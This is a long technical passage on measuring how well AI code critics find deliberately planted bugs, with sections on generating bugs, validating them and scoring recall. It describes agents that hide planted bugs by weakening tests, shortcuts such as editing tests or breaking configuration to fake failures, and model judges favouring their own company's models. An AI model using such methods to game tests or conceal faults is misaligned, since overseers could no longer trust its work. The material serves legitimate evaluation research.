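Sorting the characters makes `a + b` and `b + a` identical, so the upper limit excludes pairs that merely rearrange a sum. This left 10,310 pairs, which the researchers used to train WizardCoder-13B-Python, an open model. Given `overdue_fees`, a model like this might write:

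```diff
         if late > grace_days:
-            fees[loan.member] = fees.get(loan.member, 0) + late * daily_fee
+            fees[loan.member] = late * daily_fee
```

A member with two late loans now pays only for the last one on the list. This edit would have met all four conditions. Changing `>` to `>=` would have failed the fourth, because the old and new lines are 98% similar. The filter probably kept most one-character slips out of the training data, although programmers make them often.

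To build the MegaBugFix benchmark, Szalontai and colleagues had the model corrupt each of 3,438 correct programs ten times. They discarded duplicates, programs that Python couldn't parse, programs identical to the original or too different from it, and programs that still passed every test. That left 12,629 buggy programs, about 37% of the attempts. The trained model therefore still produced bad output, but software can detect most of it. The original programs are also short, with a median of 11 lines, and a typical bug changes two or three of them.

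In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to real projects. They took 13,407 bug fixes from 688 Python projects and reversed them, so each fix became an example of how to introduce a bug. They then used a single graphics card to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to read a correct file and write the diff that would break it. Each bug took about 17,000 tokens to generate on average, compared with 4,000 to 10,000 for asking an untrained model for a bug and 35,000 to 63,000 for asking for a rewrite.

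The trained model repeats itself less than a prompted one. When Chen and colleagues drew 200 bugs for each of 50 files, 88% of the trained model's usable bugs were distinct, compared with 62% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a prompted model. The evaluator can also adjust the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 0, 69% of the trained model's bugs were usable, but it kept producing the same types. At 1.0, only 23% were usable. The types were most varied at around 0.6.

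The evaluator can't use temperature to request a particular type of bug, or a hard one. A model trained only to write diffs produces whatever bugs its training data made likely. An evaluator who wants security holes has to collect examples and train on them, or generate many bugs and sort them. The model also doesn't explain the diff, so someone still has to write the reference description.

A second version of SWE-at-Scale partly solves both problems. The trained model first writes a plain-language instruction that describes where to make the change, what the code does now, what to alter and what effect a user would notice. Another model then carries out the instruction as an ordinary edit, without being told that it creates a bug. With up to five attempts per target, this version produced a usable bug for 94.0% of the targets, compared with 72.6% for the version that writes diffs directly.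 The instruction may be the more valuable part for testing critics, because an evaluator can read it, reject unwanted types of bug before the code is changed, and use it as a first draft of the reference description.

### Agents that plant bugs in whole projects

A bug in a large project may involve several files, and planting one requires some knowledge of how they fit together. *Agents*, models that can read files, run commands and make edits over many steps, are able to acquire it. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single model both to plant bugs and to repair them. As an inserter, the model receives a project with the software it depends on, and nothing else. It has to work out for itself how to run the tests, and then submit five files with every bug:

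1. An edit that plants the bug in the code.
2. A script that runs the relevant tests.
3. A list of the test files, so that the system can restore the originals before it judges a repair.
4. A small program that turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test.
5. An edit that deletes or weakens some of the tests that would expose the bug.

Automatic checks reject the bug if these files don't work together. The fifth file is an edit that hides the bug from the project's tests, as if the programmers had never thought to test for it. The reversed edit shows the repairer what the code should do. Someone testing a critic would apply the edit but not show the critic the reversed version, because that would reveal the answer.

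Suppose a programmer once fixed a fault in the lending system's renewals by changing two files. She changed `loans.py` so that renewing a loan moved its due date, and `reminders.py` so that the system stopped sending reminders for renewed loans. An agent could undo both changes and delete the tests that came with them. Members who renewed on time would start to owe fees, but `overdue_fees` would be unchanged, so a critic who read only that function would find nothing wrong.

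Wei and colleagues compared three sets of instructions for the inserter. The first was just to introduce bugs. The second was to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project able to run. The third was to alternate between removing code and undoing past changes, as in the renewal example. Alternating worked best, followed by removing code. The first set worked worst because the inserter resorted to superficial one-line changes, such as turning `var = 0` into `var = 1`.

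The researchers judged the instructions by how well the model, after training on the bugs, resolved 1,231 real programming tasks. This measures what a repairer learns, so the ranking may not carry over to testing critics. Removing code gives a repairer good practice because it has to rebuild what is missing, but a critic may only need to notice that a function does nothing. Wei and colleagues also call removal less natural, since real projects don't usually have large pieces missing.

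Partly for that reason, when the model tried and failed to fix a bug, they also kept its faulty repair in the code and presented the result as a new bug. In the lending system, a repairer might move the due date correctly but forget the reminders, or add a second way of calculating the date that disagrees with the first. Nobody asked for these errors, so they are closer to the ones programmers make by accident. But they are added to a bug that somebody planted on purpose, so an evaluator would need a description of both. The researchers stopped after one round because further rounds were more likely to produce bugs they already had.

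The evaluator can set a minimum number of files that the agent must change and a minimum number of tests that must fail. Wei and colleagues also tried to control difficulty through the *reward*, the score that training pushes the model to increase. The model made several attempts to repair each bug, typically eight. If a share *s* of them succeeded, the inserter's reward was

- −1 if the bug failed the automatic checks,
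- −0.8 if every attempt succeeded or none did,
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

A bug that one attempt in eight repaired earned 0.775, and a bug that seven in eight repaired earned −0.575. The inserter therefore had a reason to plant bugs that were hard but not impossible. In practice this made almost no difference. When the researchers rewarded all valid bugs equally, the trained model did nearly as well on real tasks. They suspect that a single noisy number reveals too little about what makes a bug hard. (Training an inserter against a repairer can also cause the bugs to drift in unhelpful directions.)

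The evaluator has no direct control over where the agent plants its bugs, and Wei and colleagues warn that repeated runs on the same project can produce duplicates. They suggest giving the agent a particular file or piece of code to start from. *SWE-Hub* (2026) does something similar. Its agent looks for code that the tests exercise and that other parts of the project depend on. It then picks a random pretext, such as making the code faster or simpler, and hides the bug in a change that seems to serve that purpose.

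*SWE-Hub* still instructs an agent to plant a bug. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that agents given such instructions produce bugs that lack variety and are typically far simpler than real ones, even when the prompt explains how to plant them. It instead has the agent add a new feature to the project and keeps the result if an existing test breaks. Models found these accidental bugs harder to repair than planted ones. But the evaluator can't choose the type of bug, and spends tokens on features that break nothing. Chen and colleagues found that this method used 2.29 million tokens per bug, about 130 times as many as their own trained model.

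Training an inserter costs much more than that. Wei and colleagues used 512 Nvidia H100 chips for a standard run, although that run also taught the model to repair bugs. An evaluator who needs only a few hundred bugs can give their published instructions to an existing model.

She will also need rules against shortcuts, because an agent with access to a whole project can make a test fail in many ways, such as editing the test, breaking the configuration or renaming a function so that nothing can call it. *WitnessGym* (2026) forbids its bug-planting agent from changing build files or the signatures of public functions, and from editing tests without permission. The agent may run the specified test command at most three times, and may not report success if it has changed nothing or if the test failed for an unrelated reason.

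## Checking that a planted error is real and leaves no clue

An inserter can break nothing, break two things at once, or leave a comment that points to the bug. If an evaluator misses the problem, the critics' scores will be wrong. She should run the checks below in order, because the later ones compare the altered work with the original and assume the original is right. This invented function illustrates most of them.

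```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express=False):
    """Price in euros: 4.00 up to 2 kg, plus 1.50 for each kg above that.
    Express delivery doubles the price."""
    cost = 4.0
    if weight > 2:
        cost += (weight - 2) * 1.5
    if express:
        cost *= 2
    return cost
```

### A correct original

If the original work already contains an error, a critic that reports it will seem to have raised a false alarm. The error also spoils the *clean twin*, the version meant to be correct, which critics review separately so the evaluator can measure false alarms.

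The first step is to run the original's tests and discard the original if it fails any. *DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) did this with solutions that users had submitted to a programming site, before asking GPT-4 to plant bugs in them. But an original can pass every test and still be wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* inspected repairs that had fixed the planted bugs but changed more than necessary, and found that 1.9% of them had also fixed a genuine error in the original. An evaluator can catch some of these errors by running several critics on the originals and having a person check any problem that most of the critics report.

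### A change in behaviour

Suppose a mutation rule changes `weight > 2` to `weight >= 2`, which resembles a typical off-by-one error. The change affects only parcels of exactly 2 kg, and it adds `(2 - 2) * 1.5`, or zero, to their price, so the price is the same for every weight. This is an *equivalent mutant*, a changed program that behaves exactly like the original on every input. The same change introduced a real bug in `overdue_fees`, so we can't tell from the rule alone which edits are harmless.

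Equivalent mutants penalise good critics. A critic that works out that the price hasn't changed will report nothing and be marked as missing an error, while one that complains about every comparison will be credited with finding it. If a fifth of the planted mutants are equivalent, a perfect critic will have a recall of 80%. Studies cited in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) put equivalent mutants at between 4% and 39% of all mutants in real-world development, so a fifth is realistic.

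No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. The evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping only the edits that make a test fail, but she will discard some real bugs that the tests miss.

### Tests that reach the edit

A real bug in `shipping_cost` can pass the tests in several ways. If no test uses express delivery, the line that doubles the price never runs. If the tests use only parcels of 1 kg and 5 kg, they run the comparison, but the prices stay the same when `weight > 2` becomes `weight > 3`. If the function also saved each price to a log, a wrong entry would go unnoticed unless a test checked the log.

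Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, counted such failures in twelve checks for software that tracks AI agents' sessions. Someone who had not designed the test inputs specified ten mutants, and the checks caught five. Three of the other five survived because no test input made the altered code behave differently. The remaining two corrupted internal data that no check examined. Xu and Tao then filled these gaps with new checks, which caught all five.

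*Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes an optional coverage filter like the one in *SWE-TRACE*, but it rules out individual lines, rather than whole functions, that the tests don't run. If the tests miss some lines, a language model can write more tests, and the software keeps those that the original code passes in repeated runs. The extra tests let an evaluator plant bugs in code that the project's own tests don't run. The filter only shows that a test runs the line, so the evaluator still has to confirm that a test fails after the edit.

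### One error per edit

An edit of several lines can contain harmless changes alongside the bug:

```diff
-    if weight > 2:
-        cost += (weight - 2) * 1.5
+    if weight >= 2:
+        cost += (weight - 2) * 0.5
```

Only the second line matters. If the reference description mentions both lines, a rater may mark down a critique that correctly identifies the price per kilogram as wrong and reports nothing else.

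*Precise Debugging Benchmark* prevents this by undoing part of each edit and rerunning the tests. Here, restoring `1.5` alone makes the tests pass, so the other change was harmless and the filter would reject the edit. A four-line edit has 14 partial versions to try and a 30-line edit has over a billion, which is presumably why the filter checks the largest edits less thoroughly.

The filter does not catch an edit that contains two separate bugs. If an inserter changes `1.5` to `0.5` and also makes express delivery triple the price, undoing either change leaves the other in place, so the tests still fail. Wei and colleagues use a related check for bugs that span several files. They restore one file at a time and require at least one failing test to pass again, which shows that the change to that file contributed to the failure. Two unrelated bugs in two files would also pass this check. An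 evaluator can avoid the problem by planting one-line bugs. Otherwise someone has to read each edit, and should split it into two planted errors if its two halves break different tests for different reasons.

### When a failing test is wrong

A failing test is good evidence of a bug, but sometimes the fault is in the test. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows how badly a few such cases can affect results. The benchmark tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each of its 114 items has a specification, a correct module and a buggy one. Of the buggy modules, 97 are failed attempts by language models to write the circuit, and engineers planted the faults in the other 17 by hand. None come from mutation rules. The reviewer sees the specification and one of the two modules, and must judge whether the module is correct without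 running it.

Mahmud originally had 120 pairs. In each, the correct module passed its tests in a circuit simulator and the buggy one failed. After twelve models had reviewed them all, he looked into buggy modules that had failed only a few comparisons. He found that six were functionally equivalent to their correct versions and failed only because of how the simulator works:

- One module copies its input to its output. The simulator did not run the copying step at the very start, so 2 of 100 comparisons failed. All twelve models had judged the module correct.
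- In two cases, the correct version set its output to zero before the first tick of the clock, although the specification did not ask for this. The "buggy" versions didn't, and each failed a single comparison.
- Three modules had the right logic but included an explicit simulated delay, so their outputs changed too late for the test.

The twelve models judged these six modules 72 times and accepted them 59 times. Mahmud's scoring counted every acceptance as a missed bug, so these 59 made up half of the 118 misses on the whole benchmark. Removing the six pairs cuts the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. The effect was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong reviewer, which was right in five of its six apparent misses.

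The six pairs also made the reviewers appear to have a blind spot that they did not have. Ten of the 120 buggy modules came from a code generator with extra training, and most of the reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of its bugs. All of these misses came from the three modules with delays. On the generator's other seven modules, nine of the twelve reviewers missed nothing. Without the audit, somebody might well have built a new training set to fix this apparent weakness.

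All twelve models rejected the module labeled correct in one of the remaining pairs. Mahmud traced this to a mismatch between the module and its specification that the tests don't catch. He kept the pair, which accounts for 12 of the 325 times that models rejected a module labeled correct. Such rejections were much more common than missed bugs. Other labels may also be wrong, because he examined only the buggy modules with few failed comparisons. He notes that a formal equivalence check, in which software tries to prove that two circuits always give the same outputs, would cover inputs that the tests do not.

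Zhu and Ranawat (2026), whose benchmark supplied most of Mahmud's buggy modules, made such a comparison in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* They had GPT-5.5 repair 79 faulty modules, with and without the specification. When they compared outputs in a simulator, the specification seemed to hurt, lowering the success rate from 75.9% to 64.6%. But it seemed to help once they excluded just the first of the 200 clock cycles from the comparison, raising the rate from 91.1% to 98.7%. The formal check also showed that it helped.

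An evaluator can use a formal check on a planted hardware fault before accepting the edit. *GRODE-RTL* (2026) used one to verify that each of its 85 faults could change the circuit's behaviour within 20 steps of a defined starting state. Most ordinary software is too complicated for this, so an evaluator can instead read the failing tests, starting with edits that fail only one or two, and ask whether the specification requires what each test expects.

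### Comments, names and history

After confirming that an error is real, the evaluator has to make sure that the critic can't find it without understanding the code. The simplest clue is a comment that reveals the bug. Tian and colleagues rejected programs with such comments, and 79.2% of GPT-4's first 3,000 attempts passed this and their other automatic filters. Szalontai and colleagues found that the filters still missed some of these comments. Rejecting any edit that adds a comment is safer. The prompt used for *Tricky²* (2026), a set of programs that contain both human and model-made bugs, forbids the model from adding comments or changing the formatting.

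Clues can also appear outside the edit. Mahmud removed file names and dropped eight candidate items, six because the specification contained a hint and two because a comment in the correct module marked the right answer. A critic that can run commands may also be able to look up earlier versions of a project and see exactly what changed. To keep a repairer from doing this, Wei and colleagues replace the version history with a new one after planting a bug, and the same precaution works for critics.

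A critic may also remember the original from its training data. *BenchChecker* (2026), which examines benchmarks for bug repair, cites a study in which several leading models could often name the file that needed fixing in a well-known benchmark without seeing how the project was organised. One remedy is to have a model rewrite the original before anyone plants a bug in it. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tried this on 500 programs and found that the bugs became slightly easier to repair, so the models had probably not relied much on memory. Rewriting also makes the altered line less likely to stand out when a model writes the bug too.

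### Traces of editing

Even without an obvious clue, an inserter may have habits that a critic can learn. If the inserting model always puts spaces around `*` but the project's programmers don't, a critic trained on thousands of its bugs could learn to look for lines with extra spaces and say that the calculation there is wrong. In a long file, this would remove much of the difficulty of finding the bug.

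This critic would have high recall on new bugs from the same inserter and raise few false alarms on the clean twins, which contain no edited lines. But natural errors in real code lack the clue that the inserter's edits leave, so the critic would miss most of them. It would also flag correct lines that happened to have extra spaces.

McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise tampered code, and the results provide some evidence about such traces. To make the classifiers as good as possible, the researchers added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data. Small models still performed poorly, but performance improved smoothly with size. A formatting habit should be easy for a small model to learn, so the contractors had probably left no simple trace. It is unclear whether the larger models did better because they picked up subtler traces or because they recognised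 the bugs, as a critic is supposed to do.

The researchers also looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug around 54% of the time. If the critics had relied on the same traces as the classifier, they should have done badly on these cases, so they were probably using something else, most likely the bug itself. McAleese and colleagues were studying a different question, whether a classifier could extract all the information a model has about a program's faults. They tentatively concluded that it could not, because critics so often succeeded where it failed.

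A model may also fail to use a trace that exists. Xin (2026, *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*) studied multiple-choice questions whose right answers came from real documents and whose wrong answers came from a language model. A classifier that used only surface features, such as rare words and sentence length, could barely tell right answers from wrong ones overall and did no better than chance on code. In all ten code questions that Xin read, the wrong answer differed from the right one by a single symbol or word. Xin then trained one small model on the original questions and another on a version without the surface differences. The first relied on those differences no more than the second. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the training was very short and both models answered fewer than 30% of the original four-option questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%.

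An evaluator can also test a critic directly by having the same inserter make harmless edits, such as renaming a variable or swapping two lines whose order doesn't matter. If the critic reports problems on those lines more often than on the same lines in the original, it is probably reacting to the editing.

### Acceptance checklist

For each planted error:

1. The original passes its tests, and a person has looked into any problem that several critics report in it.
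2. At least one input gives the right result before the edit and a wrong one after it, and the specification says which is right.
3. The failure comes from the altered logic, not from timing, start-up or the test itself.
4. Undoing only part of the edit does not make the tests pass, and a person who has read the edit agrees that it contains one error.
5. No comment, file name, formatting change, specification text or version history points to the edit.

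For the whole set:

1. A small classifier cannot reliably tell the altered programs from the originals.
2. Critics do not react to harmless edits by the same inserter.

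## Deciding whether a critique found the error, and computing recall

Planting gives the evaluator an answer key, but somebody still has to mark the answers. Critics write free text, and a critique that describes the planted error will rarely use the words of the reference description. The planted error in `merge_bookings`, for example, cuts the merged block short when one booking falls inside another. A critic might make any of these comments about it:

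| Comment | Describes the planted error? |
|---|---|
| A booking inside an earlier one shortens the merged block. Keep the later end time. | Yes |
| Bookings of 9 to 17 and 10 to 11 come out as 9 to 11. | Yes, by its symptom |
| Line 6 looks suspicious. | Debatable |
| The merging may be wrong in some cases. | No, too vague |
| A booking inside an earlier one lengthens the merged block. Keep the earlier end time. | No, it has the error backwards |

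The evaluator can judge a borderline comment by asking whether a programmer who acted on it would fix the planted error. A programmer given the example of 9 to 17 would soon find the cause, but one who followed the last comment would make the function worse. The third comment is harder to judge, because a programmer might spot the bug by looking closely at line 6, but the critic has not identified a problem there. Either decision is reasonable if the evaluator writes the rule down before seeing any scores.

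### Human ratings

To measure critique-bug inclusion, McAleese and colleagues showed human raters the reference description of the bug and asked, "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?" Raters answered on a scale from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included), with 4 for "I'm unsure".

A seven-point scale lets raters express doubt, but computing recall requires a yes or no for each critique. Suppose raters give 55 of 100 critiques a 6 or 7, ten a 5, and the rest 4 or less. Recall is 65% if a 5 counts as a hit and 55% if it doesn't. An evaluator should fix the cut-off in advance and report how many ratings fell near it. The OpenAI researchers mostly avoided the problem by counting how often a rater scored one critic's critique higher than another's on the same code. People rate more consistently within such a comparison than from one task to the next.

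Raters agreed with one another significantly more about inclusion than about other qualities of a critique, such as whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the question being more objective. To judge whether a critique is comprehensive, a rater has to know what else is wrong with the code, and to judge whether a comment is a nitpick, she has to decide how much the problem matters. To judge inclusion, she only has to compare the critique with the reference description of the bug. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct ratings, though, because if the reference description misidentifies the bug, careful raters will all mark the same correct critiques as misses.

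### Matching by place or by wording

Human raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators have looked for ways to do without them. Kumar and colleagues matched comments to known errors in two passes. First, a fixed rule accepts a comment if it names the right file, points to lines within five lines of the error, and gives a compatible type of problem (for example, "bug" can match "logic"). The rule counts a comment on a different file as a false alarm. If the file is right but the lines or type are wrong, the comment goes to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which can accept it, reject it, or call it a partial match worth half a hit. The rule settled about 70% of cases, leaving about 30% for the model.

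The rule's weakness is that it ignores what a comment claims. The planted error in `merge_bookings` is on line 6 of a nine-line function, so a tolerance of five lines covers the whole function. A critic could wrongly report a logic bug in the sorting and get credit for finding the end-time error. Such undeserved credit is more likely in changes as small as those that Kumar and colleagues planted. In a change of several hundred lines, a comment within five lines of the error is much better evidence that the critic found it.

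Matching by location can also reject correct comments. A missing check has no line of its own, so a critic might attach the comment to the top of the function or to the line that crashes. If an error involves two files, a critic might correctly explain it in a comment on a third file that calls them both. Using location to sort comments for a judge is probably safer than deciding by location alone.

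Comparing the words is worse. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested several automatic scores on review comments about natural defects. Four senior developers labeled a 10% sample of the comments to establish which defects the models had found. The researchers then measured how well the scores agreed with these labels, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

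| Method | Agreement with the developers |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with a reference comment (ROUGE-L, BLEU-4) | 0.21, 0.27 |
| A model scores the comment's general quality | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| A model decides whether the comment identifies a specific defect | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The table of comments on `merge_bookings` shows why word overlap does so badly. The first and last comments share most of their words, but the first is right and the last describes the bug backwards. The comment about 9 to 17 is also right, yet it shares almost no words with the first. The same three models agreed better with people when judging one named defect than when rating quality in general, which fits what McAleese and colleagues found with human raters.

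### Models as judges

A model that decides whether a comment matches a known error can be very accurate. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security labeled 50 findings without seeing the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the model on 48. In the other two, the model had rejected a true match. The researchers also checked every match the model had accepted in the whole study and found one mistake.

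Pereira and colleagues had more trouble getting consistent labels. Three of their experts sorted 60 comments into those that identified the known defect, those that made another valid point, and noise. Any two experts agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments. The model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the majority label on 71.7%. The three-way choice partly explains the disagreement, since "valid" and "noise" depend on taste in a way that "identifies this defect" doesn't. Even so, in most of its remaining errors, the model labeled a hit as just another valid point. In both studies, then, the judges tended to reject true matches, which makes critics look worse than they are.

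The choice of judge can change recall a lot. GPT-5 mini's recall of 33.7% on CR-Bench-v2 is an average over three judges that scored the same comments. Recall was 28.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 35.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 37.4% with GPT-5.4. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects recall, though not always in the expected direction. When GPT-5.4 judged one set of reviews by GPT-5.2, recall was 31.0% under the main prompt, 24.7% under a strict prompt and 23.6% under a generous one.

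An evaluator can correct for a judge's errors if she knows how common they are. Suppose the judge accepts a share *a* of the critiques that really describe the error and a share *b* of those that don't. If the true recall is *R*, the measured recall *M* will be

*M* = *aR* + *b*(1 − *R*), so *R* = (*M* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.90 and *b* = 0.05, a critic with a true recall of 60% scores 56%. To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to label a random sample of critiques without seeing the judge's decisions. Checking only the matches the judge accepted would reveal its false acceptances but miss its false rejections.

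Long critiques need to be judged with particular care. They catch more errors, but they also give the judge more chances to accept a comment that doesn't match the defect. Pereira and colleagues count a defect as found if at least one comment identifies it, and one of their systems wrote about nine comments per pull request. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of comments that don't match, and its mistakes are independent, a nine-comment review that misses the defect still has a 17% chance of counting as a hit.

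McAleese and colleagues also used GPT-4 to repeat their human evaluations automatically, and relied on it to reject some versions of the critic that did badly. It seems sensible to have a model score thousands of critiques during development and have people score the few hundred that support a published result.

### A verdict without the right reason

Scoring has to match each critique to the planted error. If it only checked whether the critic said "buggy" or "correct", a critic that called everything buggy would get perfect recall. Mahmud measured how often reviewers give the right verdict for the wrong reason. The twelve models he tested correctly called a buggy hardware module buggy 1,309 times, each time with a short explanation.

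Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the explanations. They saw the specification, both versions of the module and the output of the failed simulation, but weren't told which reviewer had written each explanation. They labeled each one as citing the real defect, asserting a defect that didn't exist, or too vague to tell. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled the disagreements. A person checked all 50 explanations whose final label was false claim, and confirmed the label for 48.

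Of the 1,309 explanations, 1,234 (94%) cited the real defect. The average hides large differences between reviewers:

| Reviewer | Called buggy, out of 114 | Cited the real defect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 113 | 113 |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 103 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 110 | 110 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 47 |

Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%. In 23 cases its explanation was too vague to tell what it thought was wrong, and in 12 it described a defect that wasn't there. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than Claude Haiku 5.5 on verdicts alone, but seven modules lower when the explanation also had to be right. GPT-4.1 had also called more than half of the correct modules buggy, so some of its successes were probably luck. A critic can flag a faulty module for the wrong reason whether the fault was planted or natural. In one module, the reset was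 wrong, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both complained about a legal way of driving an output and never mentioned the reset.

The audit also has weaknesses. The two judges agreed on 93% of the explanations, but because nearly all the explanations were right, judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 84%. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved, was 0.54. Both judges also rated explanations by models from their own company more favorably, by up to nine points in the case of Claude Sonnet 4.6. An evaluator who uses one model as judge should therefore pick one from a company whose critics she isn't testing, or at least add a second judge from another company.

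### Errors, programs and repeated samples

Recall can be defined in more than one way when programs contain several planted errors. Suppose an evaluator plants one error in each of 30 programs and five in each of another ten, for a total of 80. The critic finds 24 of the 30 single errors. In the programs with five errors, it finds 25 of the 50. It finds at least one error in each of these programs but never all five.

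| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 49 of 80 | 61% |
| Average recall per program | (24 + 10 × 0.5) / 40 | 72.5% |
| Programs with every error found | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Programs with at least one error found | 34 of 40 | 85% |

All four are legitimate, but they measure different things. Counting errors gives recall in the usual sense. Someone who wants to know whether a program is safe to release after one review needs the share of programs with every error found. The choice matters because real changes often contain several defects. The tasks that Zheng and colleagues collected average 2.37 defects each, and one has 13.

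Scoring whole programs can also make a critic seem much worse as the number of errors grows. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in machine-learning projects and asked models to repair them. The best solve rate fell from 95% in the easiest tier, with one bug per project, to 9% in the hardest, with about 50. A model that fixed each bug independently with a probability of 0.95 would completely repair only about 8% of projects with 50 bugs. The fall could therefore come mostly from requiring every bug in a project to be fixed, rather than from individual bugs being harder to fix. McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by having raters judge, for each planted bug, whether the critique included it.

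Because critiques vary from run to run, an evaluator may also want to sample several per program. The average recall over the samples estimates what a user gets from one review. The share of errors found in at least one sample is higher, and estimates what a user gets by running the critic several times and reading every critique. The critic from the filtering example caught half of the errors with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, for an average recall of 60%. Over three independent samples, it finds 99.9% of the easy errors and 65.7% of the hard ones at least once, or 83% overall. Computing 1 − 0.4³ from the average recall gives 94%, which is too high because the critic keeps missing the same hard errors.

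For the same reason, sampling this critic five times on each of 100 errors estimates its average recall about as precisely as sampling it once on each of 200 errors, not 500. Real critics may be even more repetitive. When Mahmud drew five answers per module from three models, 93% to 94% of modules received the same verdict all five times. An evaluator generally learns more from planting more errors than from sampling the same ones again.

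### How precise the number is

If a critic finds 80 of 100 planted errors, its measured recall is 80%, but another 100 errors of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval works well for proportions. With *n* errors, a measured recall of *p* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

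For 80 out of 100, the Wilson interval is about 71% to 87%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 72% to 88%, so the choice hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal for small sets and very good critics. If a critic finds 20 out of 20, the textbook interval is 100% to 100%, which leaves no uncertainty despite the small sample, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. Mahmud used the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is usually a little wider than the Wilson interval.

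To halve the width of the confidence interval for recall, an evaluator needs about four times as many errors. Finding 320 out of 400 narrows it to roughly 76% to 84%. If an evaluator splits 100 errors evenly into ten types and reports recall for each, every estimate is based on only ten errors, and finding eight of them gives an interval of 49% to 94%.

These formulas assume that the errors are independent, but errors in the same program aren't, because a critic that misunderstands the program may miss all of them. The evaluator can account for this with a *bootstrap*. She randomly draws as many programs as her set contains, allowing repeats, and recomputes recall using all the errors in each drawn program. She does this 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Pereira and colleagues did the same with pull requests, keeping all the comments on each one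 together.

Intervals of this kind don't account for mistakes by the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the interval for GPT-5 mini is 21.8% to 35.1%, which excludes the 37.4% obtained with GPT-5.4 as the judge of the same comments.

### Comparing two critics

Suppose a second critic finds 70 of the same 100 errors. Its Wilson interval is 60% to 78%, which overlaps with the first critic's 71% to 87%, and it would be easy to conclude that the data can't separate them. But both critics faced the same errors, so the evaluator can compare them error by error:

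| | Second critic found it | Second critic missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First critic found it | 65 | 15 |
| First critic missed it | 5 | 15 |

To compare the critics, only the 20 errors that just one of them found matter, not the 65 that both found or the 15 that both missed. The first critic found 15 of those 20. If the critics were equally good, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's exact test. The estimated difference is ten points, with an interval of roughly 1.5 to 18.5. If the critics had worked on separate sets of 100 errors, the interval would have been about −2 to 22.

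Pairing helps more when the two critics tend to find the same errors. If the first critic had found 25 errors that the second missed, and missed 15 that the second found, their recalls would still be 80% and 70%, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The two totals aren't enough to run the test, so an evaluator has to record whether each critic found each error.

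Pairing also reduces the effect of judges' errors. A judge that is too strict is usually too strict with both systems, so much of its error cancels when they are compared. Pereira and colleagues ran four models both with a single review pass and with Reflexion, in which the model then goes back over its review to look for bugs it missed. The three judges disagreed about how many defects each system found, but all three scored Reflexion higher for all four models. For GPT-5 mini the gain was 6.9, 11.5 or 12.6 points, depending on the judge. Eight of the twelve gains were statistically significant in a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' results on each pull request and checks how often a gap that large appears by chance. Pairing would not cancel a judge's preference for its own company's models, though, if only one of the critics came from that company.

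When many critics are compared, some differences will look significant by luck. Twelve critics make 66 pairs, and if all twelve were equally good, about three pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Mahmud used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

Recall on planted errors can also give an estimate of how many natural errors remain in a program, which was Harlan Mills's original purpose. Suppose an evaluator plants 20 errors in a large program. The critic finds 15 of them, a recall of 0.75, and also reports 30 natural errors. If it finds natural errors at the same rate, those 30 are three-quarters of the total:

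estimated natural errors = natural errors found / recall on planted errors = 30 / 0.75 = 40.

Ten natural errors would then remain undiscovered.

The estimate is rough even if the rates are equal. The Wilson interval for 15 out of 20 is 53% to 89%, which alone gives a range of about 34 to 56 natural errors. Somebody also has to check whether the 30 natural errors are real. If six of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 40 to 32.

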